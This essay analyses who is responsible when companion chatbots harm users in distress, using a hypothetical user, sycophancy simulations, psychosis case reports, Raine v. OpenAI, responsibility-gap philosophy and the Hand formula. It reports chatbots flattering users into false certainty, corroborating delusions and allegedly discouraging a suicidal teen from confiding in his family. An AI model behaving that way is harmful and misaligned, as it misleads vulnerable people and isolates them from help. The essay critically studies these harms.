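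The researchers then tested two remedies. The first, restricting the chatbot to true evidence, reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. When Mara says that her sister wants distance, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. The second remedy, telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, also helped, but spirals stayed above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Even with both remedies together, sycophancy still had an effect once it reached a fifth of replies.

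These results come from simulations, so they show that constant agreement can produce false certainty in a careful person, but not how often it does. The simulated Mara gets all her evidence from the chatbot and can't ring her sister to check. A real person usually has other sources, although Mara had fewer once she had broken off contact. Single cases are also hard to judge, because simulated users with the same starting belief and the same chatbot became sure of the truth or sure of the falsehood purely by chance. Even with a perfect description of the chatbot, an investigator couldn't predict which users it would mislead.

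### Why heavy use does not show cause

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assignments had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

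The second finding does not show that chatting longer caused harm, because participants were randomly assigned to groups but chose how long to chat. Loneliness may have led people to chat more, or something else may have caused both. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and also had more time to chat. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove that problem.

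The lack of an effect from the assignments doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. Everyone in the trial used one, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. The researchers varied voice and topic, but not how readily the chatbot agreed with people, which is the feature at issue in Mara's case.

Other studies show that the link with heavy use is unreliable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long experiment, people who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found. That result was exploratory and only just reached statistical significance, and participants again chose how much to write. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include a comparison group, which played word games for 21 days while the other participants talked to a companion chatbot. Afterwards, 62% of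 the word-game group said they had carried on for at least a while, compared with 22% of the chatbot group. So an ordinary person given a companion app doesn't necessarily get hooked. But we can learn little from this about people who seek one out when they are in distress, as Mara may have done.

### What clinical cases can show

Doctors have begun to describe patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* reports that a Danish study of health records found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for their mental health. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the researchers accept that these patients might have got worse anyway. They also think they missed many cases, because doctors in Denmark don't routinely ask patients about chatbots. The figure of 38 could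 therefore include patients whose decline chatbots didn't cause, and leave out others whose chatbots played some part.

Individual case reports give more detail, usually including other possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered, but the psychosis came back three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and started taking prescription stimulants again, and she was still using chatbots intensively. Any of these three things, or all of them together, could have caused the relapse. It would have been fairly good evidence against the chatbot if nothing but her chatbot use had changed.

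A reply can also contribute to an illness it didn't start. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), Shah and Morrin report on a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Even if the drugs fully explain why he became ill, the chatbot might have made the episode longer or more severe. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who has treated 15 patients with what he considers AI-induced psychosis, similarly told The Wall Street Journal that the technology "might not introduce the delusion" but accepts it as true and reflects it back.

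A chatbot may feature in a delusion without having caused it. Sceptics argue that delusions have always drawn on the technology of their day, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed the radio or television was sending them messages. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can respond to a user's delusion and tell him that he is right. The same commentary accepts this difference and calls it clinically inappropriate to collude with a delusion.

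Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with sycophancy and false claims from the chatbot. If they are right, the chatbot could pass the sufficient-cause test as a necessary part of a set of conditions that also includes the patient's vulnerability. They call their account provisional. The case reports fit it, but they would also fit if chatbots made no difference, because they leave out similarly vulnerable people who used chatbots and stayed well. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That might at least show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

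Clinicians also doubt that the harm usually comes from one reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article from April 2026, describes users who drift over days or weeks towards delusion or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. The but-for test therefore has to be applied to the whole run of agreement, which is also what the company's choices about training and instructions produced. Mara would probably have done the same thing if any one of the app's replies had been missing. A company that tested each reply separately could go through three weeks of messages and conclude that none of them mattered.

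### One case in six

Some invented numbers help to show what a small increase in risk would mean. Suppose 100,000 people in low spirits use an app that questions them when it should, and 500 of them have a mental health crisis within a year. Another 100,000 people, just like them, use an app that always agrees, and this multiplies their risk by 1.2. Now 600 people have a crisis. The constant agreement accounts for 100 of them, or one in six:

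attributable share = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

Nobody can say which 100. The share would be a third if the multiplier were 1.5, and half if it were 2. Civil claims generally have to be more likely true than not, so some American courts have looked for a doubling of risk when statistics are the main evidence that a product harmed a particular person.

The one in six is a net figure, so constant agreement could have caused more of the crises than that. Perhaps it comforts some people enough to prevent 50 of the original 500 crises but causes 150 new ones. The total is still 600, but agreement has caused a quarter of them. This is plausible, since many people value support from chatbots. The calculation also leaves out crises that would have happened anyway but came sooner or were worse because of the app.

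If all we knew about Mara was that she used the agreeable app and had a crisis, there would be a one in six chance that the app's agreeableness caused the crisis. That would be a weak basis for blaming the company for her stay in hospital. But the company can't use the same reasoning to defend its policy. It could truthfully tell each of the 600 users that the app's agreeableness probably didn't cause their crisis, and 100 of them would still have had a crisis because of it. A company that knew about the increase and could have avoided it would have to justify those 100 crises, even if no one could identify the people affected. However, the 1.2 is invented, and none of the studies described here measures the real figure for crises like Mara's.

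For Mara, the transcript could move the estimate far from one in six. It would count against the company if she had been planning to visit her sister, asked the app about it, and cancelled after the reply, but in the company's favour if she had said on the first day that she had already blocked her sister's number. Rerunning the conversation with different instructions could show whether the app would have answered differently, but not whether Mara would then have acted differently. It also helps to consider the harms separately. The app told her that keeping her distance from her sister would be kind, so it is clearly connected to the break between them. Its link to her stopping treatment is less direct, because it rests on a guess that her sister might have noticed and talked her out of it if they had stayed in contact.

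### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide in April 2025, and in August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they accuse ChatGPT of becoming his "suicide coach" and of systematically isolating him from the people he loved.

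The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to think positively until January 2025, then began giving him information about suicide methods. It also alleges that the chatbot repeatedly advised him to get help but several times discouraged him from confiding in his family. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find so that somebody would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to. The complaint also addresses what OpenAI could have foreseen.

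OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's claim that a full reading of the chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The filing states that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, he also said that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI system, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. (OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, but that is a point about what users may ask for, not about cause.)

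These arguments bear on different tests. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to the but-for test because they make it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT. They can't settle it, because most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, and he had lived with his for years. The other sources of information raise the problem of several sufficient causes. If he could have learned the same things elsewhere, ChatGPT's information may not have been necessary, but it could still have contributed to his death if he relied on it. The other sources also don't rebut the allegation that ChatGPT talked him out of turning to his family.

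ChatGPT's 100 prompts to seek help are OpenAI's best evidence on the probability test. If they kept Adam alive for longer, or brought him close to telling someone, the chatbot may have lowered his risk for much of that time. But they don't cancel out a reply that discourages seeking help, any more than a lifeguard's earlier rescues would excuse him for sending a swimmer into a dangerous current. Their weight depends on when they came and what the chatbot wrote next. They would matter much less if ChatGPT had also advised Adam against telling someone when he was about to do it.

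His parents' case therefore looks strongest on whether a reply led him to hide his plans, a narrower question than whether he would be alive without ChatGPT. If the logs show that he meant to tell his mother or leave a sign and dropped the idea after a reply, it is fairly easy to believe that the reply changed what he did. His family might still not have been able to save him, but they would have had a chance to try. OpenAI's case would be stronger if the full history shows that he had already decided to hide his plans, or that he did tell people and nothing changed. So far, each side has chosen which parts of the conversations to present.

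As far as public reports show, no court has yet ruled on what caused Adam's death. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in October, which the organisation expects to join the coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

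## Judging what the developer could foresee and control

Suppose the app's constant agreement did help separate Mara from her sister. The developer could still say that none of its staff knew about Mara, wrote the replies or could have predicted them. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether that is a good excuse.

### The responsibility-gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how we divide responsibility for ordinary devices. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and anyone who then uses it as intended takes over responsibility for the results. We blame the manufacturer if a candle explodes, but not if someone burns down their house with a normal one. Matthias argues that learning machines don't fit this arrangement. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour,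 so that he misses a meeting. Because the system has changed its own settings since it was installed, the manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented the delay, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks the programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but not if the weapon simply made a choice they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for that would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the weapon accepted some risk, as he would in firing long-range artillery, but the more autonomously the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame him. Nobody can punish the weapon itself, because it can't suffer.

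Applied to a chatbot, the argument goes:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, what it might do.
2. Nobody controls or can predict a particular reply from a chatbot.
3. The chatbot itself can't be to blame.
4. Therefore, when a particular reply causes harm, nobody is to blame.

Neither Sparrow nor Matthias meant this as a defence for manufacturers. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks society must either give up learning machines or find a way to deal with the responsibility gap, and he considers giving them up unrealistic because we need them for tasks such as medical diagnosis. It is much harder to argue that we need a companion app that never disagrees. If nobody could be held responsible for what such an app tells people in distress, that would be a reason to question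 whether a company should sell it.

### What the company controls

A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but he chose to drive knowing that this could happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that rejects the gap argument, uses a case like this to show that people can be responsible for events they could no longer control if they freely set those events in motion and knew the risk.

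The chapter applies this mainly to users, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or someone who travels in a self-driving car. That focus on users doesn't fit chatbots well. We can expect a commander to study a weapon before using it on other people, but Mara was the person hurt, and she had much less chance than the company to learn how the app behaved over weeks of use. The developer is more like the person in the self-driving car, because it released the app knowing that it couldn't control each reply.

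Both sides also discuss child soldiers but draw opposite lessons. Sparrow points out that officers don't really control the children they send into battle, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when a child kills civilians. The handbook chapter replies that most of us would blame the officer, because he knew that terrible things might follow and that he couldn't stop them. This seems right, since otherwise an officer could avoid blame by choosing soldiers he couldn't control. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for sending the child but not for the particular killing. Even if we accept that, a chatbot's developer would similarly be to blame for releasing it, which might satisfy Mara's family.

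Sparrow also argues that if a manufacturer has told the buyer that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. This argument applies better to deployers than to users. A developer could warn a deployer that its model tends to agree too much in long conversations, and the deployer could then test for this and write instructions against it. But Mara can't infer that the app is likely to take her side from a general notice that "AI can make mistakes." Even a specific warning might not be enough, since simulated users in the study by Chandra and colleagues still became certain of falsehoods after learning that their chatbot might be sycophantic.

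Developers also keep more control over a chatbot than Matthias and Sparrow expected people to have over the machines they discussed. Matthias describes programs that act beyond their creator's "observation horizon", and Sparrow worries about weapons that lose contact with their operators. A companion app usually runs on computers that the company owns or rents, so the company can change the app's behaviour between one message and the next. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within hours of deciding that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. But when people download a model and run it themselves, the developer may have no way to correct it later, so the developer's decisions before release matter more.

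One of Matthias's own examples suggests that a lack of control over single outputs isn't so important. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer did everything possible and isn't to blame for a false alarm. But the example also shows that people who can't predict any single diagnosis can still decide which kind of mistake their system will make more often. Chatbot developers have a similar choice between interrupting more people who are fine and missing more people who are in danger.

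### Predicting a kind of harm

Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but dismisses it in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, and therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". This seems the weakest step in his argument, because we often blame people for risks they could foresee only statistically. If an airline stopped inspecting its engines and a plane crashed, we would blame the airline even though it couldn't have known which plane would crash, or when.

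Large numbers can make a chatbot's overall behaviour fairly predictable even when each reply is not. Suppose people in distress send a chatbot 10 million messages a year, and it endorses a harmful belief in one reply out of every 1,000. If each reply is independent of the others, then

expected number = 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

standard deviation = √(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 100

The developer can't predict which replies will go wrong, but if replies were independent, the total would be between 9,800 and 10,200 in about 19 years out of 20. In practice, one bad conversation can contain dozens of bad replies, and people in distress may write things that the developer's tests didn't include, so the true total could easily be half or double the estimate. The developer can still know that the problem exists and roughly how large it is.

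Developers can also measure the rate before release. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working from outside, ran a similar test on 14 models, and the developer of the worst one could have done the same. Mara's developer could have foreseen that an app which never argues would sometimes agree with people whose despair had led them to a false and damaging belief, though it couldn't have foreseen the sentence "keeping your distance would be kind".

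Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly we describe it. Almost any product could foreseeably hurt somebody, but no developer could predict that a woman of 34 would leave her sister and then stop her treatment. A sensible test is whether the harm the developer could foresee called for the same precaution that would have prevented the harm that happened. If the developer expected constant agreement to strengthen people's false beliefs about themselves, the obvious precaution was to let the app question such beliefs, and that might well have helped Mara too.

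Under this test, a developer can have a valid excuse. Suppose the app had called Mara by a harmless nickname that a violent former partner had also used, and she had a panic attack. The developer could have predicted that some users would have painful associations with some words, but no reasonable precaution follows from that. According to the handbook chapter, there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences really are unforeseeable.

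### What is left of the gap

Some philosophers doubt that there is a gap even then. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer set two conditions for a gap. It must seem fitting to hold somebody to account, and either there is no suitable candidate or the candidates are less accountable than seems fitting. If a storm destroys a house and everyone took reasonable care, there is no gap, because nobody ought to answer for it. The panic attack seems more like the storm. In the original case, Mara's family has good reason to think that somebody should answer, but the developer is a plausible candidate. There could still be a shortfall if a dozen employees each made a small, forgivable mistake and their shares of blame seem too small for what happened to her.

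Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. Either we can trace the harm to people, in which case they are responsible, or we can't, in which case the demand for someone to blame is a mistake. This applies to chatbots as well as to weapons, but to know which case we are in, we still have to ask what the developer could have known and done. Tigard's other suggestion is more useful for Mara's family. Where blame would be unfair, other practices may still be appropriate, such as asking the company to explain itself.

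However, an explanation may be hard to get. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has conflated several problems. They distinguish four gaps, which the table applies to Mara.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | No employee could have foreseen how their own change would combine with the others |
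| Moral accountability | People who can explain what they did and why | Staff can't say, even to one another, why the app kept agreeing |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A public health service recommends the app but can't get the supplier to explain it |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and who are able to do it | A manager believes that supportive replies are good for users and leaves the risks to others |

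Finding someone to blame would close only the culpability gap. A company could admit fault and pay Mara without learning why its app behaved as it did. The gap in active responsibility may be the most important one for chatbots, because it can exist before anyone is hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her product makes people's lives better and that its bad effects aren't her concern. If everyone at the developer thinks this way, nobody will test for the kind of harm that Mara suffered.

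*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues for splitting the concept into gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control. In a chatbot company, different people can have the knowledge and the control. A research team may know that the model flatters people but have no power to delay its release, while the executive who could delay it has never seen the team's results. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of the dispute to a disagreement, older than AI, about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment.

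Danaher, by contrast, argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He focuses on tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may feel guilty whatever they do. If we leave the decision to a reliable machine and agree not to look for someone to blame, nobody has to feel that guilt.

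Danaher's argument doesn't cover most of what went wrong for Mara. Her app faced no tragic choice, because it could have asked how her sister saw things. A closer case would be a user who talks about suicide and begs the chatbot not to tell anyone, since respecting the user's wishes and protecting his life may conflict. But Danaher supports delegation only when we are confident that a system is reliable and takes account of the competing values, and few people would say that of a chatbot known to tend to agree with its users. He also considers the objection that companies will use his argument for "agency laundering", or hiding their own part in a harm behind a complicated machine. He accepts that this is a danger and says people should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

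### When not looking is a fault

A company that never examined how its app affects people in distress can truthfully say it didn't know. Whether this excuses the company depends on why it didn't know. Suppose fumes from a faulty boiler poison a tenant. If the landlord had the boiler serviced every year and the engineer couldn't have found the fault, he isn't to blame. If he never thought about servicing it, he was negligent, even though he wasn't aware of any danger, because he didn't take the care a reasonable landlord would have taken. If an engineer had warned him about the fumes and he let the flat anyway, he was reckless, because he knew of a serious risk and took it without a good reason.

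The negligent landlord's ignorance is also culpable, because he could and should have found out. Deliberate ignorance is worse. If the tenant had complained of headaches and the landlord had cancelled an inspection to avoid hearing the result, he could say that he never knew about the fumes, but he would hardly be less blameworthy than the landlord who ignored a warning.

The same distinctions apply to a developer. It may be negligent if it tests only single messages when its customers talk to the app for weeks. It is reckless if it releases the app unchanged to meet a deadline after its own tests show that the app encourages vulnerable people to cut themselves off from others. It has chosen to remain ignorant if its managers tell researchers to stop studying emotional dependence because the results might be awkward in court.

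Nobody can investigate everything, so not looking is a fault only when there was good enough reason to look. The reason is stronger when the possible harm is grave, when there are already signs of it, and when looking is easy or nobody else can do it. All of these reasons apply to the developer of a companion app. It sells to people who want emotional support, some of whom will be ill, and outsiders can't see its logs or test an unreleased version. Reading private conversations seriously invades users' privacy, but the company can learn a good deal from simulated users or from people who agree to take part in a study. The duty to find out would be stricter if the company were a fiduciary, meaning that it was entrusted with Mara's interests.

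A person's role also affects what they ought to know. In the handbook chapter's example, a driver who runs a red light because she doesn't know the rule is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to learn it. The sincere manager described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci is in much the same position. They argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road when she knew that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They find this claim more controversial when applied to the technical staff, who have less power over such decisions. An engineer who asked for a longer test has a much better excuse than the person who refused it.

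Companies may be to blame even on Michael Zimmerman's strict view of ignorance. They tend to decide in meetings what to test, and somebody there may well have said the tests were too short.

### Weighing a safeguard with the Hand formula

Even a company that knows about a risk doesn't have to remove it at any price. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended before it broke loose in New York Harbor. He proposed comparing three things: the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). It is negligent to leave out the precaution if

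B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces a risk, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability.

Suppose a companion app has a million users at risk, and its replies contribute to grave harm to 20 of them each year. A safeguard that interrupts dangerous-looking conversations and suggests other help would cut this number to 10, but would also wrongly interrupt 5,000 helpful conversations. Suppose also that we count each grave harm as a loss of $5 million and each wrongful interruption as a loss of $20, and that the safeguard costs $2 million a year to run.

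- The safeguard reduces each user's risk by 10 in a million, so P × L = 0.00001 × $5 million = $50 per user.
- The burden is $2 million plus 5,000 × $20, or $2.1 million in total, so B = $2.10 per user.

The developer would be negligent to leave the safeguard out. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the $20 cost of a wrongful interruption, because that cost would have to reach about $9,600 before the safeguard's burden outweighed its benefit.

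The formula doesn't require every possible safeguard, though. Suppose a stricter setting would prevent one more grave harm but cause 400,000 more wrongful interruptions. The extra benefit is $5 million and the extra burden is $8 million, so the developer may reasonably stop at the first setting. We should assess each step separately, because the stricter setting would seem to pass if we added the two together. The total benefit of $55 million would easily exceed the total burden of $10.1 million.

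The figures can also leave out harm caused by the safeguard. Some of the 5,000 people may have been confiding for the first time, and a standard message with a helpline number might make them stop. If the message led to grave harm for one in 500 of the 5,000, the safeguard would cause 10 grave harms, as many as it prevents. The developer therefore needs to count grave harms among all its users, including those who left after an interruption.

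A more basic problem is that the formula lets small benefits to many people outweigh a disaster for a few. Suppose the app also has 100 million users who aren't at risk, and the safeguard causes each of them 60 cents' worth of annoyance a year. That adds $60 million to the burden, making it greater than the $50 million benefit. According to the formula, the developer may let 10 more people a year suffer grave harm to spare everyone else a minor irritation. Many people would find this unacceptable, because no single user's complaint about 60 cents' worth of annoyance is as serious as that of someone who ends up in hospital.

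As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, the philosophers Simpson and Müller avoid some of this by arguing that society should reduce the overall risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to every individual. This makes a difference when the danger is concentrated in a small group. If 20 of a million users suffer grave harm, the average risk is one in 50,000. But if all 20 are among 10,000 users with a history of psychosis, the risk for those users is one in 500. A developer that looked only at the average would miss this, and might also miss a cheaper safeguard designed for that group.

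If people have a right that a company not encourage them to hide a crisis from those who could help, no saving, however large, can justify violating it. But users may also have a right to talk about their sadness without a machine treating them as an emergency, so rights don't automatically favour more interruptions. The formula also ignores who gains. If the company leaves the safeguard out, it keeps the $2 million and the users bear the harm.

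Someone also has to decide how much failure to tolerate. Simpson and Müller would set the level as low as is technologically feasible, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying entirely on what doctors consider reasonable, because a profession's opinion can reflect its own interests. It would be just as unwise to let chatbot companies decide alone how to weigh a wrongful interruption against a stay in hospital.

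### Mara at two dates

If the developer had no reports of similar cases among its own users before Mara's three weeks with the app, that might have been a fairly good excuse in 2020, but it is a much weaker one in 2026. In 2023, La Libre reported the death of the man who talked to Eliza, and researchers described sycophancy in chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI publicly admitted that an update had reinforced users' negative emotions. A developer that offers a "never argue" option to people looking for emotional support ought to have asked how that option would affect someone in despair.

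The developer might answer that the risk was only a possibility at that stage. But the Hand formula can take account of doubt. With the original invented figures, the safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm if the developer's fears were correct, and would cost $2.1 million either way. It is worth having if there is more than about a 4% chance that they are correct:

2.1 / 50 = 4.2%

The developer was probably negligent if it never considered the question. But it would have a good excuse if it had tested long conversations with simulated users in distress, found no problem and kept monitoring the chatbot after release, even though the harm to Mara would be the same.

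Now suppose she started using the app six months later, when the developer had already received 12 reports of users who left their families or stopped treatment after the app had agreed with them for weeks. The developer can fairly say that these reports don't prove the app was the cause, but it shouldn't wait for proof before doing anything. It could rerun the reported conversations to see whether the app had encouraged these decisions, and meanwhile make an exception to "never argue" when a user talks about being a burden or giving up treatment. It would be reckless if it understood the reports and changed nothing. If it stopped recording such complaints, it would also be to blame for what it then failed to learn.

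Responsibility also depends on when the reports of harm arrived and who saw them. A developer that received the first report the day before Mara's conversation began had little chance to act on it. If the reports stayed with the customer support team, the people who wrote the app's instructions may never have seen them. That could excuse those people, but not the company, which should have made sure reports of grave harm reached someone who could change the app.

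## Weighing what the user asked for

Even a developer that had plenty of warning could say in its defense that Mara got what she asked for. She was 34, and the app followed her instruction never to argue with her. If this defense succeeds, it removes much of the blame that the developer's foresight and control would otherwise bring.

### The case for trusting adults

Adults are free to choose whom they talk to. Someone going through a divorce may ring the friend who will take her side and avoid the one who will analyse her mistakes. It's hard to see why she should not be equally free to choose a sympathetic chatbot. An app that kept correcting her after she had asked it to stop would be paternalistic, because it would override her choice for her own good. Its corrections might also be mistaken, since she knows far more about her life than the company does.

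The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended this position in *Harm to Self* (1986). He relies on the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that you don't wrong a person by doing something she freely consented to. The maxim also applies to risks. If a climber who knows the dangers of a mountain slips and breaks his leg, the guide who took him up at his request hasn't wronged him, provided the guide did his job properly. Feinberg would let others interfere for a person's own good only when her choice isn't voluntary enough, or while they find out whether it is. John Stuart Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. We may grab him if there is no time to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, we should let him.

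OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar view at a US Senate hearing in May 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*, he said that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI and that companies should "trust them to be responsible with the tool". He was answering a question about censorship, not about chatbots as confidants. He was more cautious when he brought up emotional support himself, saying that people increasingly relied on AI for it. He didn't think this was all bad, but said "we have to understand it and watch it very carefully".

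Another defence is that a chatbot is a tool, and whoever misuses a tool is responsible for the result. If a man hits his neighbour with a hammer, we blame him and not the shop that sold it. But a chatbot, unlike a hammer, can influence what its user decides to do. The comparison works best when the user had already decided what to do and used the chatbot only to carry it out.

### OpenAI's terms-of-use defence

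OpenAI made the misuse argument in its November 2025 court filing in the Raine case, attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

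This defence has some force against an adult who calmly sets out to break a rule he understands. But forbidding a use is different from telling people about a risk. Even if Adam had agreed not to use ChatGPT in connection with suicide, he wouldn't necessarily have agreed to bear whatever happened if he did. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI also relied on its terms in a privacy suit, arguing that a user had consented because it had told her in its terms and privacy policy that her prompts might go to third parties. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it depends on OpenAI having disclosed what it might do. The rule about suicide included no such disclosure about how ChatGPT might reply to Adam.

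The rule also weakens the claim that his use was "unforeseeable", because a company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that somebody might. Lawyers often list every possible defence, even conflicting ones, so the word may not mean much here. OpenAI also had more power to enforce its rule than most companies, because ChatGPT took part in every exchange in which, by OpenAI's account, Adam broke it. A car-hire firm, by contrast, can't stop a customer from speeding once he has driven away.

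A user's consent can't waive other people's complaints. After the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. His victims hadn't agreed to anything he asked ChatGPT for. Mara's sister, who lost contact with her partly because of what the app said, also never asked for an app that didn't argue.

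### How much the request covers

Mara asked the app not to argue. It could have complied by listening, asking what her sister had said, or admitting that it couldn't judge. Instead it told her that keeping her distance would be kind, which she hadn't asked it to say. The table compares some other requests she could have made.

| What Mara might have asked for | What she would have accepted | What she would not have accepted |
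|---|---|---|
| "Be gentle with me" | A softer way of giving bad news | Leaving out the bad news |
| "Never argue with me" | No objections, even when she is wrong | Praise for a harmful decision |
| "Always take my side" | One-sided support in a quarrel | Encouragement to give up treatment |
| "Say I'm right to avoid my sister, whatever the truth is" | The reply that the app gave | The same approach to other decisions |

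If she had made the last of these requests while well, she would have little reason to complain about the app's reply. Her actual request supports a much weaker defence.

Consent also requires some knowledge of how the system behaves. When a senator asked about factual errors, Altman answered that "users are smart" and understand what these systems are good at. But flattery may be harder to spot, and people who can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them can't easily decide how much flattery they want. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred and trusted the sycophantic chatbot, and Schneier points out in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that they found its replies as neutral as the objective ones. In his example, a user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The chatbot answered that this unconventional behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine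 desire to understand" the relationship, which sounds like a thoughtful judgement.

A user who chooses a kind tone may also get less accurate answers without knowing it. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Mara could have wanted warmth without wanting more falsehoods, and the developer was much better placed to find out that warmth might come with more errors.

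### Wishes about one's own wishes

People can want something and wish they didn't. In a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have such a desire a second-order desire. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One is content to have it, while the other hates it and wants a different desire to guide what he does. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he satisfies his strongest desire but acts against the desire he identifies with.

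Some chatbot users sound like the unwilling addict. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that some people may recognise their dependence on ChatGPT but keep using it despite the consequences. Concerns about addiction linked to sycophancy made up about 1.4% of the discussion, which is a rough keyword-based estimate of how often people mention the problem, not how many have it.

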